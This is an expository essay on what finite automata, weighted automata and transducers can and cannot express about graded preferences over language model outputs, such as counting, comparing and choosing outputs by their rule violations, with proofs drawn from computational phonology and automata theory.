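# What automata can and cannot express about graded preferences over language model outputs

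## Automata, regular languages and four things one may ask of a constraint

A finite automaton is an abstract machine that reads a sequence of symbols from beginning to end and then accepts or rejects it. Its memory is fixed, however long the sequence is. Computer scientists have studied these machines since the 1950s, and programmers rely on them when they search text with a regular expression. More recently, engineers have used them with language models, which write text one small piece (a token) at a time. An automaton can keep a model from writing malformed output or check what the model has written.

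Some requirements on a model's output are either met or not, such as a program's need for a date in one particular format, but many preferences come in degrees. Someone who does not want a model to volunteer personal details would still prefer one such detail to six, and might accept a clumsy sentence to avoid them all. A preference of this kind ranks outputs instead of only accepting or rejecting them. How much of the ranking a machine with fixed memory can express is a mathematical question, and much of the answer comes from linguistics. In Optimality Theory, which is best known for its account of sound patterns, the pronunciation of a word is the candidate that does best on a ranked list of breakable rules. Computational linguists wanted to know whether finite automata could rank the candidates.

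### Strings and automata

An alphabet is a finite set of symbols, and a string is a finite sequence of zero or more symbols from it. The empty string is written ε. For a language model, the symbols may be characters or tokens.

Two symbols are enough for most of the theory. We can represent a model's answer as a string by writing *a* for each passage that breaks some rule, say by giving a personal detail nobody asked for, and *b* for every other passage. An answer of five passages whose first and fourth break the rule becomes *abbab*. This discards nearly everything about the answer and assumes that something has already decided which passages break the rule, which is often the hard part. A simple pattern can find a telephone number in a standard format, but not a veiled hint at somebody's illness.

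The standard definition of an automaton, given in Rabin and Scott's *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems* (1959), has four parts: a finite set of states, a table that gives the next state for every state and symbol, a starting state, and a set of final states. The machine begins in the starting state, follows the table symbol by symbol, and accepts the string if it ends in a final state. Its current state holds all the information it can use about the symbols already read. *An Introduction to Finite Automata and their Connection to Logic* (Straubing and Weil, 2010) identifies this as the crucial difference from a Turing machine, which can consult its whole history.

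Suppose an answer must never contain two violations in a row. A machine with three states, Clear, Warned and Failed, is enough to check this. The machine starts in Clear. A *b* keeps it there, and an *a* moves it to Warned. From Warned, a *b* leads back to Clear and a second *a* leads to Failed, which the machine never leaves. Clear and Warned are final. On *abbab* the machine passes through Warned, Clear, Clear, Warned and Clear, and accepts. On *baab* it passes through Clear, Warned, Failed and Failed, and rejects.

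A set of strings is a regular language if some finite automaton accepts exactly the strings in it. The logician Stephen Kleene showed that regular expressions describe the same sets. A regular expression combines single symbols by choice between alternatives, sequence, and repetition any number of times (the star). The rule against consecutive violations becomes (*b* | *ab*)\*(*a* | ε), that is, any number of blocks that are each *b* or *ab*, and then possibly one last *a*. Kleene's result holds for regular expressions in the mathematical sense, but many programming tools add features such as backreferences, which match a repeat of whatever text an earlier part of the pattern matched. *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding* (Koo, Liu and He, 2024) points out that such features go beyond the regular languages and require exponential running time.

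Some obvious extensions of a finite automaton do not let it recognize any more languages. A nondeterministic automaton may have several possible next states for the same symbol, and it accepts a string if some sequence of choices ends in an accepting state. Rabin and Scott showed that an ordinary automaton can do the same by tracking the set of states the nondeterministic one could be in, though *n* states may then grow to 2ⁿ. They also showed that automata that move back and forth over the string accept only regular languages. A filter that examines finished text with finite memory can therefore check in one pass anything it could check by rereading, though it may need many more states to do so.

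Because a finite automaton has so little memory, we can answer questions about it that no algorithm can answer for arbitrary programs. If two sets are regular, so are their union, their intersection and their complements. For the intersection, we run both automata side by side and accept when both do. If an automaton with *r* states accepts any string, it accepts one shorter than *r* symbols, so a finite search can determine whether a collection of hard constraints leaves any permissible output. If two automata with *r* and *s* states disagree on any string, they disagree on one shorter than *r* × *s* symbols, so a finite search can also determine whether they accept the same set.

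### When infinitely many prefixes must stay apart

Finite automata can do some counting. Two states are enough to tell whether a string contains an even or an odd number of *a*'s, and Straubing and Weil describe a six-state machine that reads a binary whole number of any size and decides whether 3 divides it. But a finite automaton cannot distinguish infinitely many possibilities, and there is a simple way to show when a task would require that.

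Two prefixes *x* and *y* are distinguishable with respect to a language *L* if some continuation *z* puts exactly one of the strings *xz* and *yz* into *L*. If an automaton with *r* states accepts exactly *L*, then any set of *r* + 1 prefixes contains two, *x* and *y*, that lead to the same state. From that state, only the continuation matters, so for every *z* the automaton accepts both *xz* and *yz* or rejects both, which means *x* and *y* are not distinguishable. A language with infinitely many pairwise distinguishable prefixes is therefore not regular.

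This is the useful half of the Myhill–Nerode theorem. Rabin and Scott credit the version with prefixes to Anil Nerode and a related one, with context on both sides, to John Myhill. Conversely, if the prefixes fall into finitely many groups, with no two distinguishable prefixes in the same group, then the groups can serve as the states of an automaton, and no automaton for the language has fewer. The rule against consecutive violations gives three groups: prefixes with no double violation that do not end in *a*, prefixes with no double violation that end in *a*, and prefixes that contain a double violation. The three-state machine is therefore as small as possible.

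The standard example of a non-regular language is the set of strings *aⁿbⁿ*, which consist of some number of *a*'s followed by the same number of *b*'s. Any two of the prefixes ε, *a*, *aa*, *aaa* and so on are distinguishable, because if *m* and *n* are different, appending *bⁿ* to *aⁿ* gives a string in the set, but appending it to *aᵐ* does not. There are infinitely many of these prefixes, so no finite automaton accepts the set.

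Nobody is likely to want a filter for this exact set, but someone might well want a rule that at most half of an answer's passages may be violations. The same prefixes show that no finite automaton can enforce that rule. If *m* is larger than *n*, appending *bⁿ* makes *aⁿ* acceptable but leaves *aᵐ* with too many violations.

The result for strings of two letters also holds for real text. Suppose an automaton could enforce the threshold on all text. It could then enforce it on texts made up only of copies of two passages, one that plainly breaks the rule and one that plainly does not. Treating each passage as a single step would give us an automaton that enforces the threshold on strings of *a*'s and *b*'s, and no such automaton exists. The converse does not follow, because an automaton that works on already marked strings still needs something to do the marking.

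The argument assumes that strings can be arbitrarily long, but real models produce outputs of limited length, and every finite set of strings is regular. If *n* never exceeds some bound *N*, an automaton for *aⁿbⁿ* exists, but it needs at least *N* + 1 states because the prefixes ε, *a*, …, *aᴺ* are pairwise distinguishable.

### Transducers and rational relations

An automaton that reads one string can classify it. Relating two strings, such as an input and an output, requires a machine with two tapes. A transducer is a two-tape finite automaton whose transitions each carry a pair of symbols, one for each tape.

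Kaplan and Kay (1994), in *Regular Models of Phonological Rule Systems*, illustrate this with an English example. They write the stored form of *intractable* as *iNtractable*, where *N* stands for a nasal sound not yet settled, and a rule turns *N* into *n*. The transducer for the rule has one state. One transition pairs *N* on the first tape with *n* on the second, and the others pair every other symbol with itself. The machine accepts the pair (*iNtractable*, *intractable*). It rejects the pair (*iNtractable*, *iNtractable*), since no transition pairs *N* with *N*. The machine can also write the second tape from the first, or run backwards and write the first from the second. Running backwards from *intractable*, it produces both *intractable* and *iNtractable*, because the rule turns either one into *intractable*.

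The set of string pairs that a transducer accepts is a rational relation. (Kaplan and Kay write "regular relation" and note that algebraists use the other name.) The two tapes need not advance together, because a transition may carry a symbol on one side and nothing on the other. In the example of rule-breaking passages, a one-state transducer that pairs *a* with ε and *b* with *b* deletes every violation, so it relates *abbab* to *bbb*. Koo and colleagues use the same property to connect tokens with characters, so that reading the single token *food* writes out four letters. This lets them convert an automaton over characters into one over a model's tokens, provided that the strings can be spelled with those tokens.

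If the output of one rational transducer feeds another, a single transducer can replace both, but the intersection of two rational relations may not be rational. In an example from Kaplan and Kay, one relation pairs *n* copies of *a* with *n* copies of *b* followed by any number of *c*'s, and another pairs *n* copies of *a* with any number of *b*'s followed by *n* copies of *c*. Both relations are rational. A pair that belongs to both must have *bⁿcⁿ* on its second tape. If a transducer accepted exactly these pairs, we could erase its first tape and get a finite automaton for *bⁿcⁿ*, which the argument about prefixes rules out.

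The intersection of two rational relations may not be rational, because a transducer can read its two tapes at different speeds. Kaplan and Kay prove that intersection does preserve rationality when the two strings in every pair have the same length. This matters for preferences because "better on this rule and no worse on that one" is an intersection of two relations, and there may be no transducer for the whole even if there is one for each half.

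### Accepting, scoring, comparing, choosing

"Enforcing a constraint" on a model's output can mean any of four tasks, which differ in their inputs and outputs.

| Task | Goes in | Comes out | With violations marked *a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | One output | Yes or no | Is *abbab* free of consecutive violations? |
| Score | One output | A number | How many violations are there in *abbab*? |
| Compare | Two outputs | Which is better, or a tie | Does *bab* have fewer violations than *abbab*? |
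| Choose | A set of candidate outputs | The best of them | Which possible answers to this prompt have the fewest violations? |

A plain automaton accepts or rejects an output. Scoring an output requires a weighted automaton, which has numbers on its transitions. Comparing outputs concerns a set of pairs, so the question is whether a two-tape machine can accept exactly those pairs in which the first output is better.

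Choosing is different in kind because whether a candidate wins depends on the other candidates. The string *aab* wins against *aaa* but loses against *b*, so inspecting *aab* alone cannot show whether it is the best. The candidate set may also be infinite or too large to list. In that case, an automaton can describe the set for a single input, or a transducer can relate each input to all its candidates. A fully finite-state solution would be another transducer that relates every input directly to its best output.

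With unlimited memory, a procedure that scores outputs can also be used to compare two of them, and one that compares outputs can be used to find the best in a finite list. Applying a cut-off to the score also gives a yes or no. For finite-state machines, none of these steps is guaranteed to work. For example, counting violations and clean passages is easy with unlimited memory, but no finite automaton can accept exactly the outputs that pass the threshold of one half. Each task therefore needs its own proof that a finite-state machine for it exists or that none does.

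Which of the tasks arises also depends on whether the automaton is used during generation or after it. Koo and colleagues describe the usual method for use during generation, a token mask, which looks up the tokens the current state allows and sets the model's scores for all others to minus infinity. The model then picks from the remaining tokens, and the automaton moves to its next state. If one token were one passage, the three-state machine would forbid an *a* directly after an *a* and otherwise leave the scores unchanged. A mask works on a single unfinished output and has to rule out any token after which no acceptable ending exists. An automaton used after generation is an output filter, which reads the text as the search tool *grep* reads a file. A filter can also accept or score a single answer, but if the system has drawn several answers to the same prompt, it can compare them and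 choose.

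## Counting the violations in one output

Suppose a rule allows at most two unrequested personal details in an answer. A finite automaton with four states, 0, 1, 2 and Over, can check this on marked strings. The automaton starts in 0. Each *a* moves it to the next state, each *b* leaves it where it is, and once it reaches Over it stays there. Every state except Over is final. On *abbab* the automaton passes through 1, 1, 1, 2 and 2, and accepts. On *abaab* it passes through 1, 1, 2, Over and Over, and rejects.

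For a limit of *k* violations, the same design needs *k* + 2 states, one for each count from 0 to *k* and one for everything above. No smaller automaton works, because the prefixes ε, *a*, *aa*, …, *aᵏ⁺¹* are pairwise distinguishable. If *i* < *j*, appending *k* − *i* more *a*'s brings *aⁱ* exactly to the limit and takes *aʲ* past it. A limit of 100 violations needs 102 states, which a computer can handle easily, but the state counts multiply when several rules have their own limits.

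The same four states can check for an exact count. If only state 2 is final, the machine accepts the strings with exactly two violations, and a similar machine exists for every other number. Each exact count therefore defines a regular language. Each of these machines tests for one number chosen in advance. A single automaton that showed the count by its final state would need infinitely many states, because the count can take infinitely many values.

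We also cannot always merge the separate machines into one. A union of finitely many regular languages is regular, but an infinite union may not be. For example, a two-state automaton can recognize the strings with an even number of violations, but the strings with 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on violations do not form a regular language. After *n*² violations, another 2*n* + 1 lead to the next square, but after *m*² violations, with *m* larger than *n*, adding 2*n* + 1 gives a total below the next square. The prefixes with a square number of *a*'s are therefore all distinguishable, so an automaton would need infinitely many states.

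### Two counts in one string

A fixed limit does not adjust for the length of the answer. Two personal details in a short reply may be worse than three in a long report, so one might instead require that an answer have fewer violations than clean passages. No finite automaton accepts exactly the strings with fewer *a*'s than *b*'s. The proof is the same as for the rule that at most half the passages may be violations, but with one more *b* appended. If *m* is larger than *n*, then *n* + 1 *b*'s outnumber the *a*'s in *aⁿ* but not those in *aᵐ*.

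The argument also works for other ratios, such as one violation for every ten clean passages. In each case clean passages can offset violations, so the machine would have to store the number of violations not yet offset, which has no upper limit.

A rule about every stretch of a fixed length avoids the problem. An automaton can enforce "at most one violation in any ten consecutive passages" because it only needs to track how long ago the last violation was, up to nine passages. But this rule differs from a limit on the overall ratio. It rejects a thousand-passage answer whose only two violations are adjacent, even though the answer is well within the overall limit.

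### Machines that add

In the kind of weighted automaton that suits violation counts, each transition has a whole number, and the total for a run is the sum of the numbers along it. A nondeterministic automaton may have several runs on the same string, and the string's score is the lowest of their totals. A string with no run gets the score ∞. These machines are often called min-plus automata because they use only minimum and addition. They are also called weighted automata over the tropical semiring, which is the name for numbers with these two operations.

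To count violations, we need one state and two transitions that loop back to it. The transition for *a* carries 1 and the transition for *b* carries 0. On *abbab*, the machine adds 1 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 0 and gets 2. It gives the exact number of violations in any string, however long. *Phonological Derivation in Optimality Theory* (Ellison, 1994) scores pronunciations in much the same way, with −1 for each violation and 0 for everything else.

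One state is enough because the total is not part of the state. The machine can add to the total but cannot read it, so its next step cannot depend on how many violations it has counted. A separate step has to use the total to choose between candidates. In Walther's *OT SIMPLE* (1996), a program for testing analyses in Optimality Theory, the text editor *sed* writes an asterisk for each violation, and a separate sorting program puts the best candidate first. Karttunen (1998), in *The Proper Treatment of Optimality in Computational Phonology*, objected to this division of labour. He wrote that finite-state transducers can assign the marks, but that sorting and counting them is "an off-line activity that is not a finite-state process".

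If no weight is negative, we can build a fixed cut-off into an ordinary automaton. *What's Decidable About Weighted Automata?* (Almagor, Boker and Kupferman, 2022) gives a general construction. The new automaton tracks the lowest total with which each state of the weighted machine can be reached, and treats all totals at or above the cut-off *t* as the same. If the weighted machine has *q* states, the ordinary automaton needs at most (*t* + 2)*^q^* states. For the one-state counter with a cut-off of 3, the construction produces the states 0, 1, 2 and "3 or more", which are the states of the earlier four-state machine.

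The construction depends on the total never decreasing. Suppose we change the weight of *b* from 0 to −1, so that each clean passage cancels one violation. The machine still has one state, but its score is now the number of *a*'s minus the number of *b*'s. The strings that score below zero are those with fewer *a*'s than *b*'s, and no finite automaton accepts exactly that set. A designer who wants a cut-off that an ordinary automaton can always enforce should therefore let violations add to the total and let nothing reduce it.

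Nondeterminism lets an automaton that counts violations take the smallest total over several runs, which ordinary automata don't do. Suppose a style rule requires consistent spelling, either British or American. Let *a* stand here for a word in British spelling and *b* for one in American spelling. The number of words that need changing is the number of *a*'s or the number of *b*'s, whichever is smaller. A machine with two states can compute this. Each run starts in one of the states and stays there, counting *a*'s in one state and *b*'s in the other, and the score is the smaller total. On *abbab* the two runs total 2 and 3, so the score is 2.

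No deterministic min-plus automaton computes the same score. A deterministic machine has finitely many states, so it must reach the same state after *m* *a*'s as after some larger number *n*. Any string of *a*'s alone has consistent spelling and scores 0, so the machine's running total must also be the same in both cases. If we append *n* *b*'s to each string, the machine must give both the same score, but the correct scores are *m* and *n*.

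*Determinization of Min-Plus Weighted Automata is Decidable* (Almagor, Arbel and Sheinvald, 2025) starts from a general form of this argument. A machine has a deterministic equivalent exactly when there is some bound such that a run whose total exceeds the lowest by more than that bound can never become the lowest later. The spelling example has no such bound. After a thousand British spellings, the run that counts them has a total a thousand points higher than the other run's, and enough American spellings would still make it the lower of the two.

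A min-plus automaton can score an output by the smaller of two violation counts, but not always by the larger, even with nondeterminism. Suppose one could compute the larger of the number of *a*'s and the number of *b*'s. It would give *aⁿbⁿ* a score of *n*. If *n* is large, the lowest-weight run on this string must go round loops of states, both among the *a*'s and among the *b*'s. Every loop must add at least 1 per symbol on average, since otherwise we could repeat it until one letter far outnumbered the other and the score was too low. The two halves together then add nearly 2*n*, which contradicts the score of *n*.

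### Checking one scoring rule against another

A developer who rewrites a scoring rule may want to know whether the new version gives every text the same score as the old one. For two ordinary automata, a finite search can settle whether they accept the same texts. But Daniel Krob proved in 1994 that it is undecidable whether two min-plus automata give every text the same score, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer for every pair. Almagor, Boker and Kupferman report that Krob's proof starts from Hilbert's tenth problem, the problem of deciding whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, which no algorithm can do for every equation.

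Almagor, Boker and Kupferman's own proof starts from a two-counter machine, a simple program whose only data are two non-negative whole numbers. The program can add one to either number, subtract one, jump to another line, and test whether a number is zero. No algorithm can decide for every such program whether it halts with both numbers at zero. The proof turns the program into a min-plus automaton that reads a list of commands as if it were a log of what the program did. The automaton gives the list a score of 1 if it is a true record of a run that halts with both numbers at zero, and 0 or less otherwise.

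Different runs of the automaton check for different errors. One run checks that each command can follow the one before it. Others check the tests for zero. For example, one of them starts with a total of 1, adds 1 whenever the log raises the first number and subtracts 1 whenever the log lowers it, so its total is always one more than the number. Wherever the log records the number as greater than zero, a run can branch off, subtract 1 and stop counting. The branch ends with at least 1 if the number really was greater than zero, and with 0 if it wasn't. The score is the lowest total of any run, so a single error anywhere in the log brings it down to 0 or less. An algorithm that could decide whether some string scores above 0 could therefore also decide whether the program halts.

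The automaton in this proof uses only the weights −1, 0 and 1, but the result doesn't depend on negative weights. Adding 1 to every weight changes them to 0, 1 and 2 and raises each string's score by its length. A string now scores above its length exactly when it originally scored above 0. So even with non-negative weights, no algorithm can always decide whether a nondeterministic automaton scores any string higher than a one-state automaton that adds 1 per symbol.

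Whether a comparison is decidable depends on which machines are deterministic. The table gives Almagor, Boker and Kupferman's results for two machines, M and N.

| | Do M and N always give the same score? | Is M's score never lower than N's? |
|---|---|---|
| Both deterministic | Decidable in polynomial time | Decidable in polynomial time |
| Only M deterministic | Decidable, but PSPACE-complete | Undecidable |
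| Only N deterministic | Decidable, but PSPACE-complete | Decidable in polynomial time |
| Neither deterministic | Undecidable | Undecidable |

Polynomial time means the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the machines. A PSPACE-complete problem can be solved with polynomial memory, but every known algorithm for it can take exponential time.

The right-hand column is asymmetric because a machine's scores are easy to subtract only if the machine is deterministic. Suppose both machines give every string a finite score. If N is deterministic, we can reverse the signs of its weights and run it alongside M, which gives a machine whose score is M's minus N's. M scores lower than N on some string exactly when this combined machine has a path with a negative total, and standard shortest-path algorithms can find one. If N is nondeterministic, its score is the lowest total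 among its paths for a string. Reversing the signs turns that minimum into a maximum, which a min-plus automaton cannot in general compute.

For instance, suppose the old rule adds 1 to the penalty for every violation. The new rule adds nothing for the first violation in an unbroken series and 2 for each one after it. Both machines are deterministic. The new penalty minus the old is −1 for the first violation in a series, +1 for each later one, and 0 for a clean passage. A search finds that these differences total −1 over the loop *ab*, so each repetition of *ab* makes the new rule more lenient than the old by another point.

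Most violation counters, including the two in this example, are deterministic, so Krob's theorem does not affect them. The theorem applies to scores that take the lowest total over several readings, as the spelling rule does, and it limits only what we can verify in advance about all strings. A program can still score a particular text easily by keeping the lowest total for each state as it reads.

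It would help to know when a nondeterministic machine has a deterministic equivalent. Mehryar Mohri asked in the 1990s whether an algorithm could decide this, and the question stayed open until Almagor, Arbel and Sheinvald showed that one can. They give no bound on the algorithm's running time. *Representing One Letter Weighted Automata Over the Tropical Semiring* (2026) shows that the problem is coNP-complete even for strings over a single letter, so a fast general method is unlikely.

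### Penalties that grow with distance

Some preferences concern how far an item is from where it should be. For example, a reader may want a safety warning at the start of an answer and mind more the later it comes. Counting can still express these preferences. Linguists had proposed a constraint called EDGEMOST that penalizes an item, such as the stress in a word, by its distance from the edge. Ellison replaced it with a constraint that adds a penalty of one point for each thing between the item and the edge. For the warning, a two-state machine can add 1 for each passage before the warning and nothing afterwards.

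The method fails when a constraint adds up the separate distances of any number of items. Linguists use constraints of this kind, called Generalized Alignment, to explain where stress falls. One of them penalizes each foot (a small group of syllables that forms a unit of rhythm) by one point for every syllable between it and the left edge of the word, and the points add up. In an example from *Directional Constraint Evaluation in Optimality Theory* (Eisner 2000), a word of eight syllables has feet that begin after the first, third and sixth syllables, so it gets 1 + 3 + 6 = 10 points. Another arrangement of the word has only two feet, which begin after the fourth and sixth syllables, and it also gets 10 points.

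According to Eisner, Ellison proved in 1995 that no finite-state constraint can assign these scores. The scores grow too fast with the length of the answer. If no transition of a weighted automaton has a weight above *c*, a string of *n* symbols scores at most *c* × *n*. Suppose that each violation in an answer adds its distance from the start to the score. An answer that consists of *n* violations then scores 0 + 1 + 2 + … + (*n* − 1), or *n*(*n* − 1)/2, which exceeds *c* × *n* as soon as *n* is greater than 2*c* + 1. An automaton whose largest weight is 10 must therefore give the wrong score to an answer of 22 violations.

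Constraints that give the wrong scores can still select the right winner, so this does not yet show that finite-state constraints cannot replace Generalized Alignment. Eisner had proved in 1997 that no ranked list of finite-state constraints always selects the same winners as Generalized Alignment, because Generalized Alignment can make a tone settle at the exact centre of a phrase. He also reports this stronger result in the later paper.

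The same difficulty would arise with a rule that every factual claim in an answer should have a source soon after it, where each claim adds one penalty point for every passage until its source appears. Each passage then adds as many points as there are claims still lacking a source. If at most *m* claims can lack a source at once, a weighted automaton with *m* + 1 states and weights up to *m* can compute the correct score. Without such a limit, no weighted automaton can, because *n* claims followed by *n* passages without a source already add at least *n*² points.

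## Comparing two outputs: is "fewer violations" a finite-state relation?

We can treat a preference as a set of pairs (*u*, *v*) in which *u* is better than *v*. If fewer violations are better, the set contains (*bab*, *abbab*), because *bab* has one violation and *abbab* has two. A machine that accepts exactly the pairs in this set can cancel the violations in one string against those in the other and check which string has any left over, so it does not need to compute either total.

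### Cancelling violations

A transducer with two states, Level and Surplus, can do this. It starts in Level, and only Surplus is final.

| State | Reads from *u* | Reads from *v* | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | *b* | nothing | Level |
| Level | nothing | *b* | Level |
| Level | *a* | *a* | Level |
| Level | nothing | *a* | Surplus |
| Surplus | *b* | nothing | Surplus |
| Surplus | nothing | *a* or *b* | Surplus |

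In Level, the machine skips clean passages in either string and cancels violations in pairs, one from each string. It enters Surplus by reading an unpaired violation in *v*. In Surplus it cannot read another *a* from *u*, so it accepts only if it has already cancelled every violation in *u*. On (*bab*, *abbab*), it cancels the only *a* in *u* against the first *a* in *v* and skips the *b*'s around them. Then it reads the second *a* in *v*, moves to Surplus, reads the last *b*, and accepts.

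The machine is nondeterministic, so a run may enter Surplus too early and get stuck, but whenever *u* has fewer violations, some run accepts the pair. "Fewer violations" is therefore a rational relation. One state would not be enough, because it would have to be both the starting state and a final state, and the machine would then accept (ε, ε), which is a tie.

The transducer works only because it can read the two strings at different speeds. If *u* is *aⁿbⁿ* and *v* is *bⁿaⁿ⁺¹*, it has to skip *n* *b*'s in *v* before it can cancel the first *a* in *u*. Since *n* can be arbitrarily large, there is no limit to how far it may have to read ahead in one string.

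### Reading both strings in step

A synchronous automaton reads two strings in step, so it cannot read ahead in either one. *Homomorphism Problems in Graph Databases and Automatic Structures* (Morvan, 2025) defines it as an ordinary finite automaton whose symbols are columns, formed by writing *u* above *v* and padding the end of the shorter string with □. For example, the pair (*bab*, *abbab*) becomes the columns (*b*, *a*), (*a*, *b*), (*b*, *b*), (□, *a*), (□, *b*). A relation is synchronous if one of these automata accepts exactly its pairs. The relation "*u* is a prefix of *v*" needs only one state, with an automaton that allows only the columns (*a*, *a*), (*b*, *b*), (□, *a*) and (□, *b*).

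No synchronous automaton accepts the relation "*u* has fewer violations than *v*". Suppose the automaton has read *n* columns (*a*, *b*), so *u* has *n* more violations than *v*. If *k* columns (*b*, *a*) follow, then *u* is *aⁿbᵏ* and *v* is *bⁿaᵏ*, so *u* is better exactly when *n* < *k*. For any *m* < *n*, reading *n* columns (*b*, *a*) therefore makes *u* better if *m* columns (*a*, *b*) came first, but produces a tie if *n* of them did. The automaton would therefore need a different state for every *n*.

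Both strings in this argument have the same length, so comparing only outputs of equal length would not help. Morvan uses a similar argument to show that "*u* is a suffix of *v*" is rational but not synchronous. In the pair *aⁿ* and *bⁿaⁿ*, the *a*'s that must match are *n* places apart.

### Grading each output separately

Some preferences can be decided by reading the two strings separately. A relation is recognizable if it is a finite union of products *K* × *L*, where *K* and *L* are regular languages and *K* × *L* is the set of all pairs (*u*, *v*) with *u* in *K* and *v* in *L*. *Revisiting Membership Problems in Subclasses of Rational Relations* (Bergsträßer and Ganardi, 2023) describes the same relations as those that can be decided by running a separate automaton on each string and comparing only the states in which they finish.

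If we count violations only up to three and treat higher counts as three, then *u* is better than *v* in three cases: *u* has none and *v* has at least one, *u* has one and *v* has at least two, or *u* has two and *v* has at least three. Each case is a product of two regular languages, so the relation is recognizable. A filter could run the four-state counter from the previous section on each output and compare the final states.

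To test whether a rational relation is recognizable, we put two strings in the same group if they are better than exactly the same strings. The relation is recognizable if and only if there are finitely many groups. The capped count gives four groups. The unlimited count puts each of ε, *a*, *aa*, *aaa* and so on in a different group, so its relation is not recognizable.

Every recognizable relation is synchronous, and every synchronous relation is rational, but neither converse holds. The deterministic rational relations lie between the synchronous and the rational relations. In this class, the machine's state determines which string it reads next, and an end marker shows where each string ends. "Fewer violations" belongs to this class. The machine reads to the next *a* in *u*, then to the next *a* in *v*, and repeats. If *u* has no more *a*s, it accepts if *v* has another. If *v* runs out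 while *u* still has an *a* to cancel, it rejects.

Someone who has written a comparison as a two-tape machine may want to know whether a simpler machine would do. Bergsträßer and Ganardi show that if the machine is deterministic, an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether its relation is synchronous and whether it is recognizable. For arbitrary two-tape machines, no algorithm can decide either question.

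### Combining comparisons

An output *y* is best for a prompt *x* if *y* is a candidate for *x* and no candidate for *x* is better than *y*. The "and" in this definition corresponds to an intersection, and the "no" to a complement. For a single prompt with a regular candidate set, a transducer for the preference is enough to find the best outputs, because the candidates worse than some other candidate form a regular set, and so do the remaining candidates. A machine that handles every prompt has to intersect and complement relations instead of sets.

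Synchronous relations are closed under intersection and complement, because their automata are ordinary automata over columns and the usual constructions work. (After taking a complement, we discard any sequence of columns in which a letter follows padding in the same row.) Applying a quantifier such as "some string" or "every string" to a synchronous relation also gives a synchronous relation. So if the preference and the relation between prompts and candidates are both synchronous, the relation between each prompt and its best outputs is too.

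Morvan proves a result that Eilenberg, Elgot and Shepherdson published in 1969. For an alphabet of at least two letters, a relation is synchronous if and only if we can define it in first-order logic from three basic statements: that a string ends in a particular letter, that two strings have the same length, and that one string is a prefix of another. Dictionary order is an example, since *u* comes before *v* if *u* is a proper prefix of *v* or if, after a shared prefix, the next letter of *u* is earlier in the alphabet than that of *v*. However, a statement with three alternating quantifiers ("for every string there is a string such that for every string …") may lead to an automaton of triple-exponential size.

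Transducers can't always combine preferences that they can express separately. Suppose *a* marks a violation of a privacy rule and *c* a violation of a style rule, and we prefer *u* to *v* if *u* has fewer violations of each rule. The comparison for each rule is a rational relation, but the conjunction of the two is not.

To see why, suppose some transducer accepts exactly these pairs. Let *u* be *aⁿcⁿ* and *v* be *cⁿ⁺¹aⁿ⁺¹*, with *n* larger than the number of states. The transducer accepts this pair. Consider the moment at which it has just read the last *a* in *u*. There are two possibilities:

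- It has not yet read any *a* in *v*. Up to this point it has read only *a*'s from *u* and only *c*'s from *v*. It must have gone round a loop of states that reads at least one *a* from *u*. If it goes round the loop once more, *u* gains an *a* and *v* does not. Now *u* has at least as many *a*'s as *v*, but the transducer still accepts.
- It has already read an *a* in *v*. From here on it reads only *c*'s from *u* and only *a*'s from *v*. There must again be a loop, and going round it once more gives *u* at least as many *c*'s as *v*. The transducer still accepts.

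The same example shows that the complement of a rational relation may not be rational. The pairs in which *u* has at least as many *a*'s as *v*, or at least as many *c*'s, form a rational relation, because a nondeterministic transducer can choose which letter to compare. Its complement is the relation we just showed is not rational.

A similar problem arises with a single rule if we compare only outputs for the same input. In Eisner's *Comprehension and Compilation in Optimality Theory* (2002), each candidate is one string that contains both the input and the output, with a mark at every violation. Eisner points out that "fewer marks" is a rational relation if any two candidates may be compared, but not if they must have the same input. The transducer would have to match the input symbols and cancel the marks, and the two tasks may require it to read the candidates at different speeds. This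 matters because his theorem on when choosing the best output is finite-state requires an order that is rational and compares only candidates with the same input.

Transducers' extra power also makes them harder to check. An algorithm can decide whether two synchronous automata express the same preference, or whether one preference includes another. Morvan notes that both questions are undecidable for transducers, and so is whether some pair satisfies two given relations at once. Harju and Karhumäki proved in 1991 that equivalence is decidable for deterministic machines with any number of tapes, but inclusion is undecidable even for these machines.

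### Where the common orders belong

The table gives the narrowest of these classes for several ways of preferring *u* to *v*.

| *u* is better than *v* if … | Narrowest class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| it has fewer violations, counting no higher than three | Recognizable | Each string gets one of four grades. |
| it is shorter | Synchronous | The automaton only has to see which row the padding is in. |
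| it comes first in dictionary order | Synchronous | The first column with two different symbols decides. |
| it is a proper prefix of *v* | Synchronous | The columns must match until *u* ends. |
| it has violations only at positions where *v* has them, and at fewer of those positions | Synchronous | The automaton can check each column by itself and remember whether *v* has had an extra violation. |
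| it has fewer violations, with no cap | Deterministic rational | The machine must read at different speeds to cancel violations. |
| it has fewer violations of each of two rules | Not rational | Cancelling one kind can prevent the machine from cancelling the other. |

None of the four synchronous orders is recognizable. In each, a shorter string of *a*'s is better than a longer one, so no two of these strings fall into the same group.

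The order by violation positions shows a limitation of reading two outputs in step. It never prefers an output with more violations, but it leaves many pairs undecided. For example, *abbb* has one violation and *baab* has two, but the order ranks neither above the other because *abbb* has its violation at a position where *baab* has none.

### Games whose players have automatic preferences

Research on graph games illustrates what becomes decidable when preferences are synchronous. In these games, players trace an infinite path, called a play, through a finite graph. Each vertex belongs to a player, who chooses the next edge. These games model systems that run indefinitely, such as network protocols. Most of the literature assumes a particular way of rewarding the players and develops methods only for that.

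*Games with ω-Automatic Preference Relations* (Bruyère, Grandmont and Raskin, 2025) instead gives each player an automaton that reads two plays in parallel, one symbol from each at a time, and accepts if the player prefers one to the other. Since the plays never end, the automaton has no last state to decide the result. Each state has a number, and the automaton accepts if the highest number that occurs infinitely often is even.

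The framework covers players who want to reach a target, reach it as soon as possible, or visit it infinitely often. It also covers players who have several such goals and rank plays by how many goals they achieve, or put the goals in order of priority. But it does not cover every preference for a higher long-run average reward, and the exceptions would include a preference for fewer violations per passage in the long run.

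It does cover discounted sums, in which the weight of a reward is divided by a fixed whole number at each position. Suppose each violation counts half as much as one a position earlier. If a violation at the current position counts as one point, all later positions together are worth at most one point. A lead of two points is therefore safe, and the automaton only has to distinguish leads of −1, 0 and 1 from leads too large to reverse. With an ordinary count, later positions can reverse any lead.

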